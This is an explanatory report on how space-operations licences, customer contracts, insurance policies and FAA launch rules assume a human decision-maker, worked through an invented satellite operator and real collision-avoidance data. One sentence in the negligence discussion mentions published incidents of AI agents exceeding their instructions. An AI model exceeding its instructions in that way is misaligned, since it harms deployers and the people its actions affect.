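# Rules that assume a human decides: changing space licences, contracts and insurance to say what AI may decide alone

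## What it means for a rule to assume a human decision-maker

Most licences, contracts, insurance policies and operating manuals for valuable or dangerous equipment assume that a person makes the decisions. A licence requires a qualified manager, a contract requires an authorised signature, cover under an insurance policy depends on what the policyholder knew, and a manual tells the duty officer whom to call. Software now makes some of these decisions, and satellite operations are the clearest example. A human-decision assumption is any part of a rule that works only if a person holds a post, approves an act, has a state of mind or responds at human speed. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are contained in ordinary words like "on duty", "knowingly" and "agree".

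In a request for public comment in the Federal Register (2025), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that most US federal regulation predates modern AI and often rests on "assumptions about human-operated systems". Regulators expect to trace a decision and its reasons to a human being, to find someone who is legally responsible, and to see people supervising the work. The Office distinguished two kinds of requirement. Some serve a purpose that an operator could meet in another way, and an agency can adapt these by waiver, exemption or trial. Others are in statutes that name a human decision-maker and leave the agency no discretion, so the law itself may have to change.

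The Office had asked which rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, a question that invites complaints. *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (EPIC), an American privacy group's reply, rejected that framing and called existing law a necessary protection for the people AI affects. Each view may be right about different clauses. Some drafters wrote "the controller" because only a person could do the job at the time, and others because they wanted a person who could refuse. The wording rarely shows which, so a reviser has to ask what the person was there to do before removing them.

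### How a satellite is run, and the texts that govern it

An operator is the company or agency that controls a spacecraft or launch vehicle and holds its licence. A satellite in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and is within range of any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time, so the operator's staff, working from a control centre on the ground, prepare commands in advance and send them in batches. Between contacts, onboard software keeps the satellite pointed the right way, manages its batteries and, after a serious fault, puts it into a safe state until the staff can look at it.

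Other staff calculate where each satellite is going and compare its path with tracking data on other satellites and debris. If they find a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit, they estimate the chance of a collision. If that chance is too high, they plan an avoidance manoeuvre, a change of orbit to lower it. The manoeuvre uses fuel, may interrupt the service, and puts the satellite where others may not expect it.

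Software is taking over this chain of work. Large constellations such as SpaceX's Starlink increasingly rely on automated workflows to assess conjunctions and avoid collisions, according to the survey *Space AI* (Wang, 2025). *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency is prototyping a system that would run the whole chain, from risk assessment to manoeuvre.

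Five layers of text govern the work. Treaties bind states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requires it to supervise them, and a launching state (one that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it) can be liable for damage. A national licence turns the state's duties into conditions on the operator. A contract fixes what the operator owes its customer. The two common forms of insurance are in-orbit cover for the operator's own satellite and third-party cover for harm to others. Only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, require liability cover for the time in orbit, according to Gallagher's *Regulatory developments in the space race* (2026), an insurance broker's briefing. The lowest layer is the operating procedure, a set of instructions for staff that usually identifies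 people by their posts.

An operator's licence, contract, insurance policy and internal procedure depend on one another. The policy may require the operator to comply with its licence, and the regulator may have granted the licence based on the procedure. The operator can quickly rewrite the procedure on its own, but changing the contract requires the customer's consent, changing the policy requires the insurer's, and changing the licence requires the regulator's. An operator that changes its procedure first can therefore breach the other documents.

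As an example, an invented company called Tarnside runs 200 small imaging satellites in low orbit under one licence. It has one customer contract, with a mapping firm that buys images every day, and two insurance policies, one in-orbit and one third-party. Software currently proposes each avoidance manoeuvre, and a flight controller sends the command. Tarnside wants the software to send the commands itself, starting with the night shift.

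### Four ways a text can depend on a person

Tarnside's licence says: "A qualified flight controller shall be on duty at the control centre whenever a satellite manoeuvres." Once software plans and sends the manoeuvres, Tarnside can comply by paying a controller to sit in the room. The regulator presumably wanted competent decisions, but the rule now only ensures that a controller is present. If Tarnside closes the room at night and a satellite manoeuvres, it breaks the licence even if the software performs perfectly.

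The same thing happens in regulated professions. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that many professional statutes attach a duty to a registered natural person and let a firm deliver the service only through that person. An AI system that drafts or advises is neither the person nor the firm. When something goes wrong, the authorities attribute its work, if at all, to whichever registered person they can connect to it. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registration scheme as a solution, but their account of the problem doesn't depend on it.

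The operating procedure states, "No one may send a manoeuvre command until the flight director has signed it." Suppose the software has a command ready at 03:00 and the satellite's last useful contact is at 03:20. The director may sleep through the contact or sign on a phone without studying the command, or Tarnside may let the software send it unsigned and break its own procedure. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey of AI on satellite constellations, reports that many missions require people to inspect, approve or veto manoeuvres. Drafters should distinguish between these verbs, because if nobody answers, a rule that requires approval stops the manoeuvre and a rule that allows a veto lets it go ahead. The survey also notes that control-room displays summarise decisions across the fleet because operators cannot follow each satellite in detail, so the director's signature may cover only a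 summary.

Some legislatures have already removed the assumption that a person approves each step in forming a contract. Blycha and colleagues cite section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, under which a contract formed by automated systems is not invalid solely because no natural person reviewed each step. Whom the contract binds, and within what limits, still depends on evidence of the arrangement under which the system acted.

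The in-orbit policy assumes a human decision-maker because its exclusion depends on a state of mind: "The insurer will not pay for a loss that the insured's staff caused knowingly or recklessly." Suppose the software empties a satellite's fuel tank dodging debris that posed no danger. No member of staff knew about it that night, so the exclusion seems not to apply and the insurer would pay. But the insurer could argue that whoever switched the software on with those settings was reckless, and the inquiry would then turn to what different people did several months earlier. The wording leaves both readings open because its drafters never had to choose between them.

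General law has the same difficulty. As Kolt (2026) observes in *Superintelligence and Law*, negligence refers to a reasonable person and most crimes require a guilty mind. He describes two responses. Lawyers can adapt the concepts, with a standard for the "reasonable robot" or a definition of intent for algorithms, or developers can build AI systems to refrain from conduct that would be unlawful if a human did it. He concedes that the problem is not wholly new, because courts have long had to determine what a corporation knew or intended, with mixed results.

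It is disputed how much the absence of a knowing human helps a defendant. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, has considered that defendants might call an unpredicted AI output an intervening cause, one that breaks the chain between their conduct and the harm. Blycha and colleagues answer that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not its exact course. On that view, published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have already put deployers on notice. The older negligence cases that Blycha and colleagues rely on support the principle but did not involve AI agents.

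The customer contract includes the clause "Before any manoeuvre that interrupts imaging, Tarnside shall telephone the customer's duty officer and agree a time." The software could send a message, but the clause requires a telephone call and an agreement, which assumes two people with time to bargain. The customer may have automated its night desk too.

International law has a similar clause in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires "appropriate international consultations" before a state goes ahead with an activity that might harmfully interfere with others. Ormsbee, who teaches law at the United States Air Force Academy, argues in *Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (2025) that this duty assumes decisions are made at human speed. He points to a close approach in 2021 between a Starlink satellite and one owned by another company, OneWeb, in which automated systems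 on both sides detected the danger and a dispute over communication followed. China's space station also moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites.

Ormsbee writes of split-second decisions, but most conjunctions probably allow more time, since ground tracking often gives warning days ahead. The number of manoeuvres is as much of an obstacle to relying on telephone calls as the speed of decisions. He reports that SpaceX made tens of thousands of avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2024, and even 20,000 would be about 110 a day.

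### Who decides, who answers and who pays

The sentence "the controller is responsible for manoeuvres" combines three questions: who decides, who answers for the decision, and who pays if it goes wrong. It seemed complete when a flight controller chose to move a satellite and typed the command, though even then the employer or its insurer usually paid. In space law, the payer is even further removed from the controller, because international law places liability on states. *Space law at a crossroads*, a briefing by the law firm Clyde & Co, says the practical question is how effectively insurance and indemnities pass that risk on to operators.

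Software can take over the deciding, but it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it or collect money from it. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) treats legal personality for AI as a potentially radical reform that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant. A rule that identifies the answerable person by describing the decision-maker may therefore identify nobody once software decides. The Commission warns of "liability gaps", where "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system did (quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*, 2025).

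Jesús Bernal Allende, a space lawyer, sees no such gap in the treaties. In *How Is Space Law Adapting to Autonomous Missions?*, a Kratos company podcast, he said it makes no legal difference whether a human or an algorithm chose the manoeuvre, because responsibility attaches to the activity and the space object. That helps a state with a claim against another state, but it does little for Tarnside's customer or its in-orbit insurer, whose rights come from documents that refer to staff and duty officers.

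Below the treaty level, more parties could be responsible. Jones Walker, a law firm, describes a typical deployment in which one company builds the satellite, a second develops its AI, a third launches it and a fourth operates it, with registration in yet another country. If a text leaves "the responsible party" undefined, each company can argue that it means someone else. Courts will not always accept such arguments. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

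The remedy is to answer the three questions in separate sentences. An accountable person is the named individual who answers for a decision, whether or not they made it. Tarnside could state that the software decides on avoidance manoeuvres, that the company's head of operations answers for them to the regulator, and that the company pays for any damage and can claim on its third-party insurance.

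Naming someone achieves little if that person cannot change what the software does. Blycha and colleagues report an earlier argument by Kolt that a principal's liability for its agent's wrongs depends on how much control it exercises, so an operator could escape liability by failing to control its AI. Tarnside's documents also settle matters only between Tarnside and those who accepted them, not with outsiders. As Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, a document that the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen.

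### Fixed rules and AI agents

"Automated" covers two kinds of system that a rule has to treat differently. The first is the older, rule-based kind described by the Law Commission, in which people write the rules and the same input produces the same output. Tarnside's present software could work that way: if the chance of collision is above 1 in 10,000 one day before the closest approach, raise the orbit by 500 metres. A licensing officer can read that rule and question the threshold. A flight director who signs it has in effect approved every manoeuvre it will produce, so a person still makes the decision, only earlier. A small amendment could adapt most approval requirements to this kind of system.

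An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The Law Commission's example is a person who asks an agent to book a holiday, and the agent chooses the place, searches for a room and buys the tickets. An agent at Tarnside told to keep the fleet safe and keep delivering images might trade fuel against the customer's schedule, move two satellites instead of one, or contact another operator. Nobody can list every possible action in advance. The Commission recalls that AlphaGo, an AI system for the board game Go, once played a move that expert observers thought unwise and that later proved sound. A regulator watching an unfamiliar manoeuvre would have the same difficulty judging it, without knowing how it would turn out.

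If nobody can list an AI system's possible behaviour in advance, nobody can approve it item by item, but a rule can still limit it. A delegated decision is one that the AI system may take and carry out without asking anyone first. Operating limits are the stated conditions within which it may do so, such as the largest permitted change of orbit. Bernal Allende likewise recommends containing a system rather than predicting what it will do, so that the legal question becomes whether the operator built the boundary correctly. At least part of the engineering exists, since *On-Orbit Space AI* describes filters that alter a proposed action to keep it within set limits, such as those on fuel, power and pointing.

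Such limits suit quantities that the satellite can measure on board. "Do not endanger another spacecraft" is harder to enforce, because a filter can apply it only as well as the tracking data allow. Bernal Allende adds that several autonomous systems, each behaving as designed, can interact to produce an outcome that no one's risk model included.

The two kinds of software are also harder to separate than their names suggest. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* concerns a controller that learns to avoid debris by trial and reward. Once training stops, such a controller may well give the same output for the same input every time, as a fixed rule does, but its rules aren't written in a form anyone can read. If it only chooses a thrust, it is hardly an agent either. The useful test for a drafter is whether the operator can state beforehand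 what the software will do in each case, whatever the supplier calls it.

Official definitions help little with that test. *Mind The Gap* (2026) collects several that use words for human thought, including a New South Wales government framework in which agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent partly by the absence of a human who approves each action, so the definition depends on what the software is permitted to do, and the same software stops being an agent if an approval step is added. A licence condition is easier to check if it lists the commands the software may send, the satellites it may send them to and the largest change each command may make.

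## Listing the decisions and the time each allows

Before Tarnside can state which commands its software may send, it needs a list of the decisions it makes. The command log is a better starting point than job descriptions, which cover the staff but leave out whatever the software already does. Tarnside can take a month of commands, including those that the satellites' own software issued, sort them by purpose and find out who or what made each choice. Rare events such as retiring a satellite may not appear in the log, though, and a decision to ignore a warning produces no command. Settings, such as the collision risk at which a satellite must move, are also easy to miss.

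For each decision, Tarnside records the time available, whether anyone can undo the result, and who else it affects. The time available starts when staff or software know enough to choose, and ends at the last moment when the choice can still take effect. That moment often comes well before the event because of the gaps between ground contacts. The inventory includes the people affected because many of them have rights under the licence, the contract or the insurance policies. Tarnside's inventory might look like this, with illustrative times.

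| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point the satellite and take an image | Minutes to a day | Yes, on a later pass, but the moment is lost | Customer |
| Choose which images to send down first | Minutes, during a contact | Yes, until new images overwrite the old | Customer |
| Enter a safe state after a fault | Seconds to minutes | Yes, usually within days | Customer |
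| Stop transmitting because of radio interference | Minutes | Yes | Customer, other radio users |
| Make a small routine orbit correction | A day or more | Yes, at a cost in fuel | Operators who rely on the published path |
| Make an avoidance manoeuvre | Hours to days | The orbit yes, the fuel no | Other operators, customer, in-orbit insurer |
| Accept or refuse responsibility for moving | Hours | Only until the other operator relies on the answer | The other operator |
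| Publish a new predicted path | Minutes to hours | Yes, but others may have acted on it | Every operator nearby |
| Change the collision-risk threshold | Weeks | Yes, for future cases only | Regulator, insurers, other operators |
| Install a software update | Weeks | Only if the satellite still accepts commands | Customer, insurers |
| Retire a satellite | Months, or days if a part is failing | Only early on, while fuel remains | Customer, regulator, operators in lower orbits |
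| Choose where a satellite re-enters | Days, while staff can still steer it | No | People on the ground and in aircraft |

Disposal shows why a single figure for the time available can mislead. Operators can take months to decide when to retire a satellite, but that time can run out without warning, because a satellite must be working to steer itself down. In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) listed four Starlink satellites that failed before it could dispose of them. It suspected hardware faults in all four and expected one to stay in orbit for about ten months. SpaceX says it retires satellites based on reliability forecasts rather than waiting for a critical part to break.

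It brought down 260 satellites in those six months, according to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting*. That is ten a week, so a person spending half an hour on each would need five hours a week for a fleet of around 10,000. Avoidance manoeuvres are far more frequent, and each has to go through a series of steps with its own deadlines.

### A conjunction, hour by hour

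The chain begins with tracking data from the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron, which keeps a catalogue of objects in orbit. *Automating Maneuvers* (Newman and Hejduk, 2024) describes how satellite operators use it. An operator submits its satellite's predicted path, including any planned manoeuvres. Every eight hours, the squadron compares that path with those of all the catalogued objects, usually for the coming week. If the comparison shows another object entering a set volume around the satellite, the squadron sends a warning called a Conjunction Data Message, which gives the expected position and velocity of both objects at their closest approach, and the uncertainty in each. The first warning typically arrives about seven days before the closest approach.

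The operator, or a specialist service, then estimates the probability of a collision. The calculation is quick, but judging the result may take longer. Newman and Hejduk warn that the probability alone is often not enough, because the angle of approach and the quality of the tracking also matter. Moving a satellite based on poor data can make the approach more dangerous.

Most operators consider acting when the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. At the European Space Agency (ESA), passing that level typically means several teams start work on a plan, but it doesn't by itself change the orbit, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), which draws on an article in The Space Review. The Space Review article objects to handing the whole process to software because the probability then becomes, in effect, permission to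 move. The same probability can justify different decisions depending on the age of the data, the fuel left and whether the other object can move.

SpaceX moves its satellites when the probability of a collision reaches 3 in 10 million, and also when the expected distance is too small. A large fleet has reason to be this cautious because small risks add up. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision risk of about 1 in a million, according to Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026). Starlink could reach a total of a million manoeuvres by June 2027, based on SpaceX's forecasts. If Lewis's estimate holds for all of them, the remaining risks add up to about one expected collision.

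Once staff have decided to move, they compare possible manoeuvres and submit the chosen path for screening, in case it creates a new conjunction. Since the squadron screens every eight hours and an operator may miss a round, Newman and Hejduk advise allowing 16 hours for screening. Submitting the path also lets other operators see it in their own warnings. If the other object is a working satellite that can move, the two operators have to agree who will do so, or both may move into the same place. NASA says that operators generally settle this by telephone or email, and that a manoeuvre may take several days to plan and carry out. Sending the command then takes a few minutes once a ground station is in range.

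Suppose a piece of debris will pass one of Tarnside's satellites at 06:00 on Friday. Tarnside wants to fire the thruster at 03:00, and the last contact before then is at 02:00. To leave 16 hours for screening, the flight director has to choose a manoeuvre by 10:00 on Thursday, during office hours, when there are colleagues to ask.

Faster screening would allow a later decision. The US Commerce Department's traffic service returns results on demand in two to five minutes, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*. SpaceX advertises results within minutes on its Starlink website. With such a service, Tarnside could wait until about 01:45 on Friday and use tracking data that is nearly 16 hours newer. It would probably make fewer unnecessary manoeuvres. Nathan Benz, who managed a NASA test described below, said that his team sometimes makes a manoeuvre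 it could have avoided by deciding later. But Tarnside would then be deciding in the middle of the night, when a sleeping director is much more likely to delay the decision than at 10:00.

Starlink satellites work to even shorter deadlines. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, describe the system as it worked in 2023. About every ten minutes, each satellite recalculates its path for the next 48 hours and checks it against warnings sent from the ground. Routine orbit corrections are fixed 12 hours ahead, after which only the collision-avoidance software may change the plan. A manoeuvre usually follows within about five hours of the final plan, or within about an hour if the satellite is climbing or descending. If a person had to approve each manoeuvre, both the review and the satellite's next contact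 with the ground would have to fit into that interval.

### What it would cost to review every manoeuvre

SpaceX reported that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, 65,137 by the first generation and 142,015 by the second. It put the yearly rate at about 36 per satellite for the first generation and 46 for the second. Together, these figures imply a fleet of roughly 9,800 satellites averaging about 42 manoeuvres each per year.

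Starlink satellites made 50,666 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2024, according to Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), though a figure of about 50,000 is sometimes given for the whole of 2024. The count rose to 144,404 in the next six months. SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, as de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, so the increase is weak evidence of how much more dangerous the orbits had become.

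Starlink's rate is a high estimate for Tarnside, which uses the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000. Lewis says in TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* that most satellites made only a few manoeuvres a year before Starlink. The table uses three a year as a low estimate and an assumed 30 minutes of a person's time for each manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvres per satellite per year | Review hours a year, 200 satellites | Review hours a year, 10,000 satellites |
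|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 42 | 4,200 | 210,000 |

Even at the high rate, Tarnside would have about 23 manoeuvres a day to review. One desk staffed around the clock provides 8,760 hours a year, and the reviews would fill less than half of them. At 1,700 working hours a year per person, that desk needs about five people, however busy they are. Workload alone is therefore a weak argument for removing Tarnside's flight controller, and the cost of overnight staffing is a better one.

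With 10,000 satellites, the high rate means a new manoeuvre every 75 seconds on average. Twenty-four reviewers would have to be on duty at all times, which takes about 124 staff. A company of that size could probably pay them, but it would find it harder to finish every review in time, since conjunctions arrive at uneven intervals and some leave only an hour.

These sums leave out warnings that lead to no manoeuvre. Many operators receive several warnings a day, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* by Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues. If Tarnside's staff see only the manoeuvres the software proposes, nobody checks the warnings it dismissed, and wrongly dismissing a warning is more dangerous than proposing an unnecessary manoeuvre.

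The rate per satellite will also change as others launch. Doubling the satellites in a band of orbits roughly quadruples the pairs to watch, according to Tommaso Sgobba, director of an international association for space safety, quoted by Infobae. A single neighbour can have a large effect. SpaceX made 1,809 manoeuvres in six months to avoid one Chinese satellite, and ten objects accounted for about 13,500 manoeuvres. Four of the ten belong to Satellogic, which, like Tarnside, runs small imaging satellites.

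### When people had to coordinate

The telephone calls and emails that Tarnside's software would replace have a mixed record. In August 2019, ESA and SpaceX exchanged emails about a close approach between ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus and a Starlink satellite. The estimated collision probability was then about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX saw no need to move. It later rose above 1 in 1,000, ten times ESA's threshold. SpaceX said a fault in its on-call paging system had kept the person on duty from seeing the later messages. ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September.

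The two companies in the 2021 OneWeb case did contact each other, but they disagree about what happened. OneWeb said SpaceX had switched off its satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer around it. SpaceX told the FCC that there had been no near miss and that the satellites would not have collided even if neither had moved. If OneWeb's account is right, the engineers made the approach safe by leaving OneWeb alone to decide how to move.

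In the two Tiangong cases of the same year, the two governments seem not to have talked to each other. China told the United Nations that its space station had moved in July and October with a crew aboard, and that one of the Starlink satellites had been manoeuvring continuously, which made its path hard to predict. The United States replied that its own estimates had not reached the level for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. The two governments evidently judged the same approaches by different standards.

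More recent cases follow the same pattern. In December 2025, a newly launched Chinese satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, according to a SpaceX vice-president cited in Bug's *SpaceX-ov Starlink izbjegao je 300.000 sudara sa satelitima u 2025*. SpaceX has also complained that a spacecraft belonging to Astroscale, a Japanese company, made an unannounced manoeuvre. TechRider reports that Astroscale denies this and says it gave notice. Disagreement over whether notice was given is a familiar problem in contract disputes, and Tarnside can prepare for it by logging when it sends each message and whether anyone acknowledges it.

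Automated collision avoidance still depends on other people's information. SpaceX recorded 22 cases in the six months to May 2026 in which a satellite failed to reduce its collision risk as intended. It blames 19 on poor or late predictions of the other object's path, and three on an outage of the website that distributes the squadron's warnings. Five of the 19 involved newly launched satellites that no one had yet screened properly, a gap that can last from a day to several weeks. Three of those five involved satellites from a Chinese launch on 10 December, probably the one behind the 200-metre approach. SpaceX classified these cases itself, and few other operators publish anything comparable.

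SpaceX mostly handles the coordination problem by moving its own satellites. Infobae reports that they move on a warning without waiting for the other operator. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in six months. SpaceX's approach works only if the other satellite keeps to the path its operator has announced, a condition NASA has accepted in an agreement with SpaceX. But SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Only about half of the operators whose manoeuvring satellites it encountered had shared their flight paths. SpaceX has an interest in these figures because it wants regulators to impose the same duties on its competitors, but ESA and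 NASA engineers would probably agree that secrecy makes avoidance harder.

Borowitz and colleagues find no broadly agreed rules on how operators should respond to a predicted collision, though the European Union has proposed some. Until such rules exist, Tarnside's inventory should state, for each decision, whose data the decision relies on, whom Tarnside must tell, and what happens if nobody answers.

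### NASA's test with two automated fleets

A rule that the same side always moves stops working when both fleets are automated. Hejduk and colleagues explain that each fleet may finalise a manoeuvre only hours ahead, too late for the other to learn of it through screening that runs every eight hours. Even if one fleet has agreed to do all the avoiding, the other may be making a routine correction at the same time.

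NASA faced this problem with Starling, four small satellites it built to test autonomous flight. Their launch would have released them in the middle of the Starlink fleet. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the two groups still met. NASA, SpaceX and several partners therefore designed a shared screening service, with a target of sending out warnings less than a minute after receiving a new path.

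The partners first considered accepting a new path only if it created no dangerous conjunction. They dropped this rule because it penalised whichever operator updated its paths most often, and because a path that was safe on submission could become unsafe when another operator's satellite drifted. In the version they adopted, each serious conjunction appears on a shared board, and each operator can claim responsibility for it, refuse it or take no position. A refusal may simply mean that the satellite has no thruster or that too little time remains. Once one operator has claimed a conjunction, the other should avoid changing course. Licensing authorities can inspect the record later to check an operator's conduct without directing its decisions.

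For the test, the team planned to lower the risk level that counted as a conjunction, which would produce enough practice cases without real danger. Staff would deal with any serious approach by hand, and people would monitor the automated system and could stop it with a kill switch. The test was due to start in January 2024, but one of the four satellites kept needing to restart its software, and Newman and Hejduk put the new date at 20 May.

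In March 2025, NASA reported that Starling had accepted responsibility through the service, then planned and carried out on its own a manoeuvre that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. This is good evidence that two automated fleets can divide the work without a telephone call, but weak evidence of reliability, since NASA describes a single manoeuvre and gives no count of attempts or failures. A later article, ISS Tracker's *Making multiple breakthroughs in spacecraft swarms*, refers to manoeuvres in the plural.

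The claim may be the most useful part of the design for Tarnside. Accepting responsibility is a separate decision from choosing a manoeuvre, and it commits Tarnside to another company before any manoeuvre begins. A licence or procedure that lets software "plan and execute manoeuvres" might not cover that decision.

### What AI was doing in mission operations by late 2026

Automated decisions were routine in satellite operations by late 2026, but much of the software that made them was not the kind of AI that worries most regulators. Starlink's avoidance system, as Hejduk and colleagues describe it, compares a satellite's path with a list of objects and changes the path until the risk falls below a set level. The operator can state that rule in a sentence, even if it can't predict which path the satellite will take.

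Starling went further. NASA's *What is Starling* lists among the mission's firsts a general-purpose automated reasoning system on board a spacecraft, and planning shared by several spacecraft without a central controller. According to NASA, another program tested on Starling can predict orbits and plan the satellites' own thruster firings. A third, which NASA developed with the start-up EraDrive, navigates without GPS by using cameras and a catalogue of known satellites.

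Language models had a smaller role. In the best-known example, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory drove the Perseverance rover on Mars in December 2025 along routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned from images. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover before sending them, so each drive was an approval decision, meaning that it took effect only after people had agreed to it. Neither NASA nor SpaceX describes a language model choosing or sending manoeuvres for Starling or Starlink.

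"Autonomous" is a poor word for sorting these systems in a licence or a contract. It often means that the satellite does the calculation on board, but Newman and Hejduk argue that this hardly matters when a fleet is in almost continuous contact with the ground. They look instead at whether the software uses up-to-date information from outside the fleet, and whether a person reviews and approves each action. By the second test, Tarnside's software would become autonomous the first night it sent a command itself.

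## Finding where launch and satellite licences require a person

Tarnside has an inventory of the decisions it makes. It now has to read the rules that bind it as a licence holder and mark whether each one requires a person, a post or only a result. A rule requires a person if only a human being can satisfy it. For example, under the US amateur radio rules, a station's control operator "must be a person". A rule requires a post if the company must create a position with certain powers, such as a mission director. It requires only a result if the company may choose its own means. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches and re-entries, has many rules of this last kind, including a limit on risk to the public of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches.

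To mark a rule, Tarnside can imagine software replacing whoever the rule mentions and ask whether the company could still comply. This is easy when the rule concerns a result or explicitly mentions a human. Rules that name a post are harder to mark because the answer depends on what the holder has to do.

### Checking the definitions first

In the FAA's rules, "person" includes companies as well as individuals, and "operator" means the holder of a licence or permit, according to *Organization and Definitions* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations). A duty on "the operator" of a rocket therefore falls on a company, which can use software to perform it. In the FCC's satellite rules, "operator" sometimes means the individual at the controls, so a reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both sets of rules will misread one of them.

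Other definitions depend on a person without mentioning one. The FAA defines liftoff as any motion of the launch vehicle "with intention to initiate flight". Software can start the engines, but a person must have the intention. If a software fault launched a rocket when nobody meant to, the company could argue that there had been no liftoff, and so the FAA's risk limits for orbital launches, which apply only from liftoff, did not apply. This argument would probably not help the company much, because the FAA's definition of a mishap includes the malfunction of a safety-critical system, regardless of intention.

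The FAA's definition of "crew" is another example. It covers employees and contractors who work on the flight of a vehicle that carries people, and the FAA defines both pilots and remote operators as crew members. Software that steers a capsule with passengers is neither a pilot nor a remote operator under these definitions, so a rule that gives a duty to the pilot might apply to nobody.

### Who approves a US launch

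The FAA once required a launch company's safety organisation to include "an employee of the launch operator", called the launch director, who had final authority to approve each launch (section 417.103, Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). A second employee, the safety official, checked the company's safety work and had direct access to the launch director. Software could not hold either job because it is not an employee.

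Part 450, which the FAA adopted in 2020 to replace the older launch rules, is less definite. The current section 450.103, *System safety program*, in the eCFR, requires the company to designate "a position" for each launch or re-entry, whose holder is responsible for the safe conduct of the licensed activities and has authority to give final approval to proceed. The FAA calls this position the mission director, and the safety official is now a position too.

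The new wording no longer requires the mission director to work for the launch company, so a contractor could presumably do the job. The arguments against letting software do it are stronger than those in favour. The section refers to the safety official as someone "who" communicates problems, and it requires the mission director to make sure that the official's concerns are addressed. It also makes the mission director responsible for safety, and a regulator can't hold software accountable. A company might still argue that software is allowed, since a position is an entry on an organisation chart and the section doesn't state that a human must hold it. The applicant must describe its lines of approval authority to the FAA, so the agency would see the arrangement before deciding on the licence.

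The company could more plausibly keep a human mission director and change how that person gives approval. Section 450.103 requires a position with authority to give final approval, but it sets no time or method for doing so. The mission director could approve the launch based on a summary from software that checks the rocket and the weather. The company could also ask the FAA to accept advance approval, subject to conditions that the software checks during the countdown. But the word "final" suggests a decision close to launch, and advance approval would leave the safety official little chance to raise a late concern.

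A smaller change helps companies that use software. The safety official used to monitor whether personnel complied with the company's safety procedures, but now monitors compliance in general, which includes procedures that software carries out.

### How software can end a flight

The rules for stopping a rocket in flight allow much more automation. Flight abort is the FAA's term for ending a flight in a controlled way to protect the public, for instance by shutting down the engines or breaking up the vehicle. Traditionally, an officer on the ground watched the tracking data and sent the command by radio. Rockets can now carry a computer that monitors the flight and triggers the abort itself.

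Section 450.108, in the eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, sets out the steps for aborting a flight, none of which requires a person to give or confirm the command. Before launch, the company works out flight safety limits, which define when the flight has to end. It must then use a flight safety system that tracks the vehicle and applies those limits. The system "must abort flight" when valid real-time data show that the vehicle has broken a limit. It must also do so when the vehicle nears a condition that could disable the system and further flight might break a limit. If the tracking data become invalid, the system follows a method that the company chose in advance.

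The FAA defines a flight safety system to include equipment on the vehicle, equipment on the ground, and the functions of "any personnel" who operate either. One company's system may therefore include an officer with an abort button, while another's may have no personnel at all. Both companies have the same duty to abort.

The rules also account for human speed by requiring the company to set limits that allow for the delay between a rocket breaking an abort rule and the system responding. Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket is travelling at two kilometres per second. If an officer needs four seconds to notice the problem and send the command, the rocket covers eight kilometres. If an on-board computer needs half a second, the rocket covers one. The company with the officer has to set its limits further from the area it is protecting, and it may have to destroy some rockets that could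 have recovered. A regulator can therefore allow for slow human reactions without requiring or banning a human.

How reliable the flight safety system has to be depends on the harm a failure could cause. The FAA measures this harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of deaths and serious injuries expected if a particular failure happens. The system has to meet one set of requirements if a reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas the company doesn't control, and another if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01. A failure with a one in 50 chance of seriously injuring one person scores 0.02, so the first set applies whether a computer or an officer makes the decision.

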